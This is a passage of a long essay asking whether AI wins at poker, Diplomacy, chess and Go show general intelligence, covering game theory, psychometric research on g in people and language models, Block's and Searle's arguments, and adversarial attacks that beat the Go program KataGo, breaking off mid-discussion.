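In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe Libratus as three modules. The first shrinks the game by treating similar situations as identical. A $101 bet is nearly the same as a $100 bet, for example, and the module sorts the 2.4 billion possible card combinations in the last betting round into 1.25 million groups. The program then uses counterfactual regret minimisation to compute a strategy, called the blueprint, for the smaller game.

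The blueprint was detailed for the early betting rounds and coarse for the later ones. When a hand reached the third of the four rounds, the second module computed a finer strategy for the rest of the hand. It could not treat the rest as a separate game, as a chess program treats an endgame, because the right play depended on what the program would have done earlier with other cards. Libratus therefore searched for a strategy that, by its estimate, would let the opponent do no better than against the blueprint, whichever relevant cards the opponent held.

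The third module filled gaps in the blueprint, using the professionals' bets to decide which gaps to fill. This was the closest Libratus came to learning from its opponents. It computed an equilibrium strategy for bets they had made and might make again, rather than modeling how Jason Les or Dong Kim liked to play.

Pluribus also began with a blueprint, which took eight days to compute on a single server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing. To deal with the rock-paper-scissors problem, its search during play let each player choose among four ways to continue beyond the point where the search stopped: the blueprint, or versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. An unbalanced plan, the equivalent of always playing rock, scored poorly because opponents could switch to a reply that exploited it. Before each action, Pluribus worked out what it would do with every hand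 it might hold, then took the action for its actual hand.

Much of the resulting play was familiar to professionals, but some was not. The strategy Pluribus learned fit their view that most players should not enter a pot by merely matching the big blind. But Pluribus used "donk betting", in which a player who ended one betting round with a call opens the next with a bet, far more often than professionals do. They usually consider it a mistake.

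### Why equilibrium play cannot lose with two players

Pluribus never adapted to the people at its table, and Libratus adapted only in the limited way described above. To see why a program can afford this in a two-player game, let $u(x,y)$ be the average winnings of a player who uses strategy $x$ against an opponent who uses $y$, and let $x^*$ and $y^*$ form an equilibrium. By definition, the opponent cannot earn more against $x^*$ than by using $y^*$. In a zero-sum game, whatever the opponent does not gain, the player does not lose. So for every strategy $y$ that the opponent might use,

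$$u(x^*,y) \ge u(x^*,y^*)$$

If the players take turns in each seat, so that the rules favour neither, the right-hand side is zero. The player who uses $x^*$ then cannot lose on average, whether the opponent is a beginner, a champion or someone who has memorised $x^*$. The proof uses no information about $y$. The player can still lose a particular hand or session.

This safe strategy wins less than it could against weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player only ties on average with someone who always plays rock, while a child who noticed the habit would win every game. The equilibrium player does better in poker because opponents can lose money through many kinds of mistakes, such as folding a certain winner. Even so, it profits less from them than a strategy aimed at a particular opponent's weaknesses would. Brown and Sandholm considered targeting an opponent this way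 risky, since the opponent can change too, and they note that existing methods needed too many hands to learn what a person picks up quickly.

Real programs only approximate an equilibrium, so their guarantee is also approximate, and the difference can matter. In the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, programs beat top players, but people learned to beat the programs with experience. Brown and Sandholm suggest this may be because the programs' training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

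*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a report on contests between language models, lists opponent modelling and adaptation among the skills that poker requires. Its poker contest reveals both players' cards after every hand so that the models can learn about each other. Human professionals do need these skills, but the AI programs Libratus and Pluribus won without modelling individual opponents, so winning at poker does not show that a player can model its opponents.

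### Why the guarantee lapses with more players

With three players, the proof fails because the money you lose need not go to the opponent who caused the loss. An equilibrium rules out only changes of strategy that would profit the player who makes them, so one opponent can still make a change that earns them nothing but costs you a good deal, with the money going to the third player. Two-player poker also avoids outright collusion, as Brown and Sandholm point out.

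A game can also have many equilibria that are incompatible with one another. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. For three players, standing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees is an equilibrium, but so are 40, 160 and 280, and 80, 200 and 320. If each player works out a different one of these and takes a position from it, they could end up at 0, 160 and 320. Two of them would then be only 40 degrees apart, even though each followed an equilibrium strategy. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

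Pluribus used counterfactual regret minimisation in six-player poker, although nobody has shown that the method must reach an equilibrium there, or that an equilibrium would be worth reaching. Carnegie Mellon University said the program "dispenses with theoretical guarantees of success". The evidence for Pluribus is its results, including a win rate that stayed fairly steady over 10,000 hands while the professionals looked for weaknesses.

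### What the three games share

Machines can win at poker even though players cannot see each other's cards, so a game does not have to be fully visible for a machine to master it. The closed rules that poker shares with chess and Go may better explain why machines can win at all three. These rules are a complete, fixed list of legal moves, their effects and the conditions for winning. In poker, everyone knows which cards exist, so a program can list every hand an opponent might hold and calculate how likely each one is.

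Because these games have closed rules, computers can simulate them exactly and with little computing power, whereas they can only approximate something like a car. Programs can therefore practise as much as their owners can pay for. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training. Each game ends with an undisputed score. The conditions also stay the same, so what a program learns from the start of training still applies in the match.

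Simulation is especially valuable for counterfactual regret minimisation, which requires working out what would have happened if the program had acted differently. In self-play, the program has access to both copies' strategies and can go back and try every alternative. A company that raised its prices last year cannot rerun the year with lower prices to compare the results.

The statistician Leonard Savage drew a related distinction in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). To use his theory of rational choice, a decision-maker lists the possible states of the world, the available acts and the consequence of each act in each state. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can add it to the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. Savage called a simplified description like this a small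 world. Using one means assuming that the details left out don't matter to the decision, and the theory's recommendation is only as good as that assumption. In poker the assumption is safe, because the rules determine what can happen in a hand.

A "small" world can still be hard. Savage himself gave chess as a case where nobody could plan every move in advance for every contingency, even though the world is only a board and 32 pieces. Programs have not done that either. But closed rules guarantee that nothing will happen outside the list of possibilities, however long that list is.

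In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is prompt and accurate, and people learn in situations like those where they will use the skill. In a wicked one, feedback is missing, late or misleading. Hogarth's best-known example is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who felt patients' tongues to predict which of them would develop typhoid. He was very often right, because he was spreading the disease with his hands. Every correct prediction made him more confident, and more experience could only have made things worse.

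By this standard, poker is a rather wicked environment for a person, but simulation can make it a kind one for a program. Luck often makes good decisions lose and bad ones win, and an opponent who folds usually doesn't show the cards. Zinkevich and colleagues calculate that in poker with fixed bet sizes, a player who is better by a hundredth of a small bet per hand would need over a million hands to be 95% sure of finishing ahead. A program that trains by simulation has access to all the cards in its practice hands, and can compare its action with every alternative.

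### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy has closed rules and can be simulated well, but these were not enough to make it as suited to self-play as poker. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 wins. Each turn, all players write their orders in secret, and the orders take effect at the same time. Units can support one another, including units of other players, so much of the game is about finding allies. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages and can cooperate only through their moves.

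Diplomacy has complete rules that a computer can simulate exactly, and its result is clear. The first difficulty researchers noticed was the number of options. A player can have up to 17 units with an average of 26 legal orders each, which can give more than 10<sup>20</sup> possible actions in a single turn. Often only a few of them are good. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents a case in which only two of Austria's possible actions would spoil a strong French position, and a random choice would find one of them about once in a million tries.

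The program DORA searched for good actions by making small changes to ones that already worked. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and became better than any person at a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. So the huge number of options was not a lasting obstacle.

The results were different in the seven-player game. When Bakhtin and colleagues had one program that had learned from human games play against six copies of DORA, it did extremely badly. When one copy of DORA played against six programs that had learned from human games, DORA underperformed. Self-play had produced a way of playing that worked well among copies of DORA but badly among players with other habits. This is the same problem as in Lemonade Stand, and it matters far more in this game than in poker. Similarly, drivers who practised only with one another could settle on either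 side of the road, and either would work until one of them joined traffic that used the other side.

The 2021 tests used programs that imitated people, which are not quite the same as people. But Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that DORA's method also did poorly in games with several human players. They argue that in games involving cooperation, self-play alone is not guaranteed to produce good play with humans, however much computing is used. The method lacked information about how people play, which the rules do not contain.

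Later programs added a model of human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a method that looks for strong moves but penalizes those that stray too far from that model's predictions. Such programs can predict people's moves at least as well as programs that only imitate people, while playing much better.

Meta's Cicero used the same idea for the full game, with private conversations. Its developers had records of 125,261 games from a website. About 40,000 of those games included messages, nearly 13 million in all. One part of Cicero predicted what the other players would do and planned moves that suited both Cicero and a potential ally. A language model then turned the plan into messages, and filters removed those that were nonsensical or unwise to send. Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40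 games in an online league under an assumed identity. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Cicero's result is impressive, but different in kind from AlphaGo's. Cicero was a very good player among league players, but it did not win a match against the best in the world, as AlphaGo did. It also relied on a large store of human experience, which AlphaZero and Pluribus did not use. A program can learn a game with closed rules from scratch, unless success depends on fitting in with other players, in which case it also has to learn what they expect.

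### Driving

Driverless cars also have to fit in with people, and driving has no closed set of rules. Traffic law does not list everything that can appear on a road, and a police officer's raised hand can override it. Developers can simulate traffic only as well as they can model other drivers. The goal is also less clear than in a game, since a car has to balance safety, speed and the convenience of everyone else.

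In November 2026, California barred Waymo, a sister company of Google, from running its cars on the state's freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says that nobody was hurt and nothing collided, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports these events and the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have been over that distance.

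The freeway incidents and the crash figures are each misleading on their own. The incidents are what one would expect from a system that meets a situation its training covered poorly. Chess has no equivalent, because nothing from outside the rules can appear on the board during a game. But the crash figures show that machines can also do well when the rules are not closed. A system can be much safer than people over millions of ordinary miles and still handle a rare situation in a way that few people would. Reaching that level of safety took years of driving on real roads, where each practice mile takes real time and a mistake can injure someone, whereas AlphaZero could lose millions of games to itself without harming anyone.

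### Mathematics, code and open-ended tasks

Even if AI wins only where the rules are closed, such areas include more than games. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Software developers write tests that a piece of code either passes or fails. In both cases a machine can try something, get a clear verdict within seconds or minutes and try again, which is much the same arrangement that made self-play so productive.

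The essay *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* argues that more and more tasks are coming to look like chess. It says AI advances when people find a new way to do a task that suits machines, combining moderately good judgement with enormous speed and memory. Its rule of thumb is that "the easier something is to measure, the easier it is to automate." This has held up well on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics with answers that a computer can check. When the essay appeared in 2025, the best models solved about a quarter of the test's problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of its hardest tier, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026).

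Mathematics is also much broader than chess. AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for each game, while one proof checker can verify proofs about numbers, shapes or probabilities. Strong results across mathematics are therefore better evidence of general ability than strong results at any board game, even though both have clear rules.

But only part of mathematics and programming is closed. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement was worth proving or that its definitions capture what the mathematician had in mind. Code can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody thought to test, or do what the customer asked for but not what the customer needed. Savage's question of whether the list left out something important applies again in these cases.

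In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where someone can reliably check the result, and on open-ended ones. They also call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. If they are right about the gap, success at chess, Go and poker is a poor guide to performance on open-ended work, because all three games are verifiable tasks.

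AI could be improving at open-ended tasks even as the gap grows, if it is improving faster at tasks with closed rules. The gap is also hard to measure, because measuring how far AI lags at running a company or raising a child would require an agreed way to score those jobs. Developers who had such a score could start using it for training.

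## Why chess skill suggests intelligence in a person but not in a program

Most people would guess that a world chess champion is cleverer than average, even if they knew nothing else about the champion. The argument from game victories applies the same reasoning to programs. Psychologists have studied chess and intelligence in people for about a century and have found a link, but a weaker one than most people would expect. The link also depends on facts about people that need not hold for programs.

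### The general factor in human mental tests

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to have a good memory. Psychologists measure such links with a correlation, which is 1 if two scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The average correlation across a wide range of mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

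Spearman proposed that a single general factor, $g$, lies behind these correlations. In the simplest version, a person's score on test $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

Here $g$ is the same for every test, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly test $i$ depends on $g$, and $e_i$ covers luck and anything specific to that test. If $g$ and all the scores have a standard deviation of 1, tests $i$ and $j$ correlate at $\lambda_i\lambda_j$, and $g$ accounts for a share $\lambda_i^2$ of the variance in test $i$. If every $\lambda$ is 0.7, any two tests correlate at 0.49 and $g$ accounts for 49% of the variance. In practice, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50%. A person who scores 115 on one such test, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, has an expected score of about 107 on another.

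Psychologists disagree about what produces the correlations. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes psychometric $g$, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological $g$, a single mental capacity that causes them. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the summary could exist without the capacity. If each test draws on many small abilities, any two tests will share some, and their scores will correlate. A more recent theory, mutualism, holds that abilities strengthen one another as a child develops. For example, reading builds vocabulary, which makes reading easier.

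We can predict one of a person's scores from another without knowing which theory is right. Which theory is right matters for machines, though, because a chess program may have no general capacity, no stock of abilities that serve many tasks and no childhood.

### Chess skill and mental ability

*The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. The average correlation between chess skill and cognitive ability was 0.24, so cognitive ability accounted for about 6% of the variance in skill. The correlation was much the same for fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. It varied more with the kind of player and the content of the test.

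| Ability and players | Average correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning, samples of young players | 0.32 |
| Fluid reasoning, samples of adults | 0.11 |
| Fluid reasoning, unranked players | 0.32 |
| Fluid reasoning, ranked players | 0.14 |
| Numerical tests, all players | 0.35 |
| Verbal tests, all players | 0.19 |
| Visuospatial tests, all players | 0.13 |

At a correlation of 0.24, a player one standard deviation stronger at chess than another would on average score only three or four IQ points higher. The low correlation for visuospatial tests is surprising, since chess players have to picture positions that are not yet on the board.

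Full-scale IQ, which combines several kinds of test, had an average correlation of 0.10 with chess skill, too small to distinguish from zero. But this average came from six correlations, including one of −0.51 in a group of elite young players. Without that group, the average was again 0.24.

In 2007, the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who attributed expertise mainly to long, deliberate practice, claimed with two colleagues that IQ and expert performance at chess do not correlate at all. The weak correlations for ranked players and adults give him some support. However, the ranked players' ratings varied less than those of chess players in general, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Similarly, height would seem to matter little in basketball if we compared only professionals. Burgoyne and colleagues also could not separate the effects of age and skill, because all the adults were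 ranked and most of the young players were not.

Chess players as a group do seem to be bright. In the five studies that reported full-scale IQ, they averaged 120.5, against about 100 in the general population. This may be partly because bright people are more likely to take up chess. So it is reasonable to guess that a champion is brighter than the average person, but not that the champion is brighter than the players they beat.

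### Whether learning chess improves other abilities

If learning chess made people more able in general, a program that had played millions of games might also have gained some general ability. Psychologists call it "far transfer" when skill in one area improves performance in a distant one. Sala and Gobet, in *Beyond the 64 Squares*, collected 24 studies with 5,221 participants to find out whether chess lessons at school improve mathematics, reading and general cognitive skills.

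In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), the same two researchers compared the evidence on chess lessons, music lessons and exercises for working memory. The average effects were small to moderate, but better-designed studies found smaller ones. This suggests weak designs produced at least part of the apparent benefit. For example, if one class gets chess lessons and another gets nothing new, the chess class may improve because of an enthusiastic extra teacher. A fairer test would give the other class equally enjoyable lessons in something else.

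Chess skill probably correlates with intelligence mostly because intelligent people learn chess faster or enjoy it more. A strong player had most of their general abilities before learning chess, whereas a program starts with what its developers gave it, which may be of no use outside the game.

### How people and programs reach mastery

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues against judging AI by its skill at games because such skill suggests intelligence in a person but not in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person has to learn it with abilities that also serve many other purposes. In 1973 Allen Newell listed some of the abilities that psychologists had found in chess players, including planning, several kinds of learning and the ability to see a situation in a new way. Many researchers assumed that a chess machine would need them too. Chollet replies that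 people can apply general abilities to chess, but "there is no clear path from the specific to the general", because a program can take shortcuts that no person could.

Chollet describes two ways to give a program skill at a task without giving it general ability. Developers can build in knowledge, as IBM's team did with Deep Blue, or supply practically unlimited training data, as DeepMind did for AlphaZero through self-play. When people write the solution into a program, he thinks the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a mathematical proof. This comparison fits Deep Blue better than AlphaZero, which found its own way of playing. Chollet accepts that a machine that learns may be intelligent, but says skill at a task its developers knew in advance cannot show that it is. He would instead measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

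We also trust the inference in people because we already know a lot about what people can do. We know Kasparov can hold a conversation, cook a meal and find his way home because he is a person, and nearly everyone who plays chess badly can do these things too. His chess skill at most suggests that he is somewhat more able than other people. If all we know about a new program is that it wins at chess, those wins are our only evidence that it is intelligent.

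### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let $B$ mean that a player has broad ability and $M$ that the player has mastered chess. Then

$$\frac{P(B \mid M)}{P(\text{not } B \mid M)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not } B)} \times \frac{P(M \mid B)}{P(M \mid \text{not } B)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely mastery is with broad ability than without it. As an invented example, suppose that one person in five has broad ability by some agreed standard, and that these people master chess with a probability of 0.02 and everyone else with a probability of 0.005. The likelihood ratio for people is then 4. Suppose also that one in a hundred programs built for chess has broad ability, and that these programs master the game with a probability of 0.9 whether they have broad ability or not. The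 likelihood ratio for the programs is then 1.

| | Broad ability | No broad ability | Masters with broad ability | Masters without it | Share of masters with broad ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 200 | 800 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 1,000 chess programs | 10 | 990 | 9 | 891 | 1% |

In this example, learning that a person has mastered chess raises the probability that they have broad ability from 20% to 50%. For a program, the probability stays at 1%. It would also have stayed the same if we had started from 10% or 60%, because broad ability makes no difference to a program's chances of mastering chess, so the odds are multiplied by 1. The programs are far more likely than people to master chess, but that does not change this result.

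The ratio of 4 for people is close to what the research suggests. If chess skill and general ability both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.24, people in the top fifth for ability are about 3 times as likely as everyone else to reach the top 0.8% in chess.

The equal probabilities for programs are easier to dispute. Perhaps it would be easier to produce a champion from a broadly able system, which would make the ratio greater than 1. But specialisation can also reduce breadth, as with Deep Blue's chess chips. If broad systems usually played worse than specialised ones, winning would be slight evidence against breadth. A ratio near 1 seems fair for programs like Deep Blue and AlphaZero, but it would be much too low for a system that nobody had prepared for chess.

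### Using a test on a new population

Psychologists validate a mental test by checking what its scores predict in a particular population, and the same test may measure something else in another. An English vocabulary test is a reasonable guide to verbal ability among adults who grew up speaking English, but among recent immigrants it may mostly measure how long they have been learning the language.

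Test scores are weaker evidence of intelligence in machines than in people. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of a kind found in intelligence tests. As Chollet points out, developers who know what a test contains can work out a general solution and write it into the program, so the score reflects the developers' reasoning. Human test-takers do not normally have someone to work out the solution for them, so test designers have little reason to guard against this.

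After IBM's Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a stricter test. Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ tests for the computer. In the easier version, its developers could add data and algorithms, as they had for the quiz. In the harder version, the computer would have to organise the information itself, using only the algorithms it already had. Detterman would count only success at the harder version as true intelligence.

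Language models can now score above the human average on IQ tests. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence. They say that performance on such puzzles correlates, at best, with one kind of wider ability "in one species". The correlation may not hold for a language model, so it has to be checked against how the model does on other tasks.

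A program's chess score is not an IQ, even when it is reported on a similar scale. *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022) proposes a "Game Intelligence" score based on results, mistakes and the strength of the opponents. The human average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, as on an IQ test. Magnus Carlsen averages 161 in world championship games, while Stockfish averages 172 in games against other programs. Fewer than one person in a million would score 172 on an ordinary IQ scale, but Stockfish's score covers only chess.

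### What is hard for people and for machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around was very hard. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Perception and movement are extremely complex, but they feel effortless to us because evolution has shaped them in animals over hundreds of millions of years. Chess feels hard partly because our brains did not evolve for it.

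Multiplication is a more extreme case than chess. According to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime, though every step is simple. The essay places chess between multiplication and the tasks people do well. People are fairly good at judging the patterns on the board, which is why machines took so long to beat them, but they are bad at exploring thousands of lines of play.

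When a person does something very hard, we assume that they can also do things most people find easy. This assumption works because people largely agree about what is hard, but it fails for machines. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov, but one of its developers had to sit at the board and move the pieces. Moravec's paradox does not mean that perception will always be beyond machines. Driverless cars now see well enough for ordinary roads, but that ability came from separate work rather than from better chess programs.

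We also have to be careful about inferring inability from failure. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks when behavioural differences between people and machines reflect deep differences in ability and when they are superficial. He uses a distinction from cognitive science between performance, what someone does on a particular occasion, and competence, their underlying capacity. A tired speaker may muddle a sentence in a language they know well, and a tourist who doesn't know the language may recite one correctly from a phrasebook. A chess victory is likewise a performance that could come from broad or narrow competence.

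Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even very capable AI systems to fail sometimes at tasks that people find obvious. They call this mix of abilities "strange intelligence" and argue that such failures do not by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. One silly mistake is therefore about as weak a basis for judging a machine's intelligence as one brilliant game.

### General factors in language models

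Unlike programs built for one game, language models can attempt many different tests, so researchers can check whether their scores correlate as people's do. Ilić and Gignac took results for 3,862 models from a public website, removed near-duplicates to leave 591, and compared their scores on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, history and medical knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, well above the figure for people.

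Studies of newer models have found similar patterns. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for most of the differences among 156 models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, finds a dominant factor in July 2026 data on 96 configurations of leading models. One model can appear several times with different settings. The studies use different methods and tests, so the figures in the table are only roughly comparable.

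| Group | Number of tests | Share of variance for the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| People, typical studies | Varies | 40–50% |
| 591 models, Ilić and Gignac | 12 | 66% |
| 156 models, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 | 75% |
| 96 configurations, Zhu | 12 | 79% |
| 19 models, Krakauer | 5 | 90% |

Zhu also tested whether a model's general level predicts its results on tests of professional work and of multi-step tasks with software tools. On average, the simple mean of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variance in each of these tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that one number per model predicts most scores well, though some models specialise. It cites an analysis that found a second pattern, nicknamed "Claudiness", of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which is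 common in Anthropic's Claude models.

These results are good evidence that a language model that scores high on one test is more likely to score high on others. In terms of the Bayesian example, the likelihood ratio is greater than 1. The results are therefore evidence against treating every AI success as an isolated trick.

But the reasons for the correlation may differ from those in people. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main factor often reflects a model's size. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, and human populations have no equivalent. Newer models also tend to be better all round, and in Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. General progress cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the main factor still accounted for 77% of the variance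 after Zhu removed the trend over time. Krakauer notes that companies also train their models with well-known tests in mind.

Krakauer suggests that the general factor may be weakening as models specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four later ones, after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Four models are too few to settle this, and Zhu's larger and newer sample still has a very strong general factor.

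Even a strong general factor in language models does not show that a program that wins at chess is smarter than people. Deep Blue and AlphaZero could not attempt the tests in these studies, so the correlations do not apply to them. If researchers added to the sample a hundred chess programs that excelled at chess and scored zero on everything else, the correlation between chess and the other tests would fall and might become negative. The general factor also ranks models only against one another, so a model's rank does not show whether it is ahead of people or behind them. If a company trained a language model heavily on chess, the model's chess results would be weaker evidence of its other abilities than those of a model that had learned the game from general text.

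## Whether a winning program understands the game

A chess program could understand chess without having general intelligence. Understanding a game, in the ordinary sense, means grasping why moves are good or bad well enough to handle unfamiliar positions and notice when a rule of thumb does not apply. A program can sometimes win without this understanding. Whether it is conscious, meaning that being the player feels like something, is a separate question. Human champions win, understand the game and are conscious, so it is easy to assume that the same is true of a winning machine.

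### Endgame tablebases

An endgame tablebase is the clearest case of winning without understanding. It stores the result of perfect play for every chess position with a small number of pieces. To build one, a computer carries out the backward reasoning behind Zermelo's theorem in full:

1. It lists every position with a given set of pieces and marks each checkmate as lost for the player to move. For captures and promotions, which change the set of pieces, it uses tables it has already finished.
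2. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to one that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it can mark nothing more. The remaining positions are draws.

If the table also records how many moves each win takes, a program can play perfectly by looking up the position after each legal move and choosing the best move. In 2012 a team at Moscow State University completed such tables for seven pieces, counting the kings, which cover more than 400 trillion positions. The longest forced win takes 549 moves, and strong players can't see a plan in much of it.

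In 1977 the computer scientist Ken Thompson challenged Walter Browne, an American grandmaster, to win with a king and queen against a king and rook. Textbooks treated this as a routine win, but Thompson took his moves from a computer table, which led to a defense no human would have played, and Browne failed to win within the 50 moves that the rules allow. He studied the endgame, tried again, and captured the rook on his 50th move. The table contained only positions and results, but using it produced a better defense than any person could manage.

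### Block's argument from a lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block used a much larger table to argue that behaviour alone cannot make something intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its makers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with it and types the next line. After the person's reply, it finds one that starts with all three lines, and so on. The argument has three premises:

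1. If intelligence were just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone said, anything with that capacity would be intelligent.
2. The machine has the capacity, at least for an hour.
3. The machine is not intelligent. It only retrieves answers that its makers worked out, and Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster".

Intelligence must therefore depend partly on how a system produces its responses.

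The first premise is just the view that Block was attacking. Critics of the argument usually deny the second or the third. It is hard to believe that a device that only matches text is intelligent, though one can insist that any machine with sensible answers to everything is intelligent, however it finds them.

The more common objection is that nobody could build the machine, and a chess version has the same problem. If the table listed whole games, as Block's lists whole conversations, it would need about 10<sup>123</sup> entries, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A table of positions would be far smaller, with about 10<sup>47</sup> entries. At one atom per entry, it would use about a thousandth of the Earth's atoms. A billion computers, each handling a billion positions per second, would need about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> years to fill it in.

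Block anticipated this objection and replied that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which one coherent counterexample can refute whether or not anyone could build it. His reply seems right. In chess, the seven-piece tables already show that perfect play over trillions of positions does not require understanding.

The objection matters for judging real programs, because a program that plays all of chess or Go well cannot have stored the answers. KataGo, a leading Go program, uses neural networks that take up less than a gigabyte, far too little to list any noticeable share of Go's positions. It must have some method that also works on positions that are new to it. But that method need not amount to understanding, since Deep Blue faced new positions in every game and handled them mostly by calculating.

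### Searle's chess room and Dennett's degrees

John Searle thought that no program could understand anything merely by running, however good its method. In his best-known thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book for manipulating the characters. Searle gave a chess version in *I Married a Computer* (1999). A man who does not know chess sits in a room and receives symbols that stand for chess positions but mean nothing to him. He looks up what to do in a book and passes other symbols out. If the book is good enough, he wins, and people outside conclude that he understands chess. Searle held that they are wrong, and that a computer running a chess program doesn't understand chess either.

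Many critics reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole room might understand chess even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, do all the work in his head, and still not know what he was doing.

The argument may be weaker for chess than for Chinese. In the Chinese version, the man has nothing to connect the character for "rice" with actual rice. A chess player needs no such connection, because a knight is defined by how it moves, and a bottle top could take its place. If the man worked out which symbols stood for which moves, and why some of them led to a win, he would have little left to learn about the game. He might still lack the feeling of playing chess, but that concerns consciousness rather than understanding of the game.

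The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who disagreed with Searle for much of his career, argued that competence often comes without comprehension. Termites build ventilated mounds without a plan, and a calculator adds without knowing what numbers are. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett argued that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of many competences working together. On this view, there is no single point at which a system goes from blindly following rules to understanding.

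Dennett also gave an example from chess, in which a programmer says that a rival's program thinks it should get its queen out early. This description may help predict the program's moves, even though no line of its code mentions bringing out the queen. So a general idea can be present in how a program plays even if nobody wrote it in.

Searle's view implies that no experiment on a program's play could show that it understands the game, while Dennett's implies that experiments can show how much it understands by finding which ideas it can use and where they fail. Researchers have looked for such ideas and failures in programs that learned by self-play.

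### The blind spot in KataGo

KataGo learned Go by a method much like AlphaZero's and plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for its weaknesses that involved training other programs to beat it. These programs practised against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of themselves, and learned only from their own moves. They could also use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

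A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training had used. This looks like a technicality, and after the researchers added a rule about when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

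Repeating the training against the protected version of KataGo produced an attacker with a much more interesting method. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

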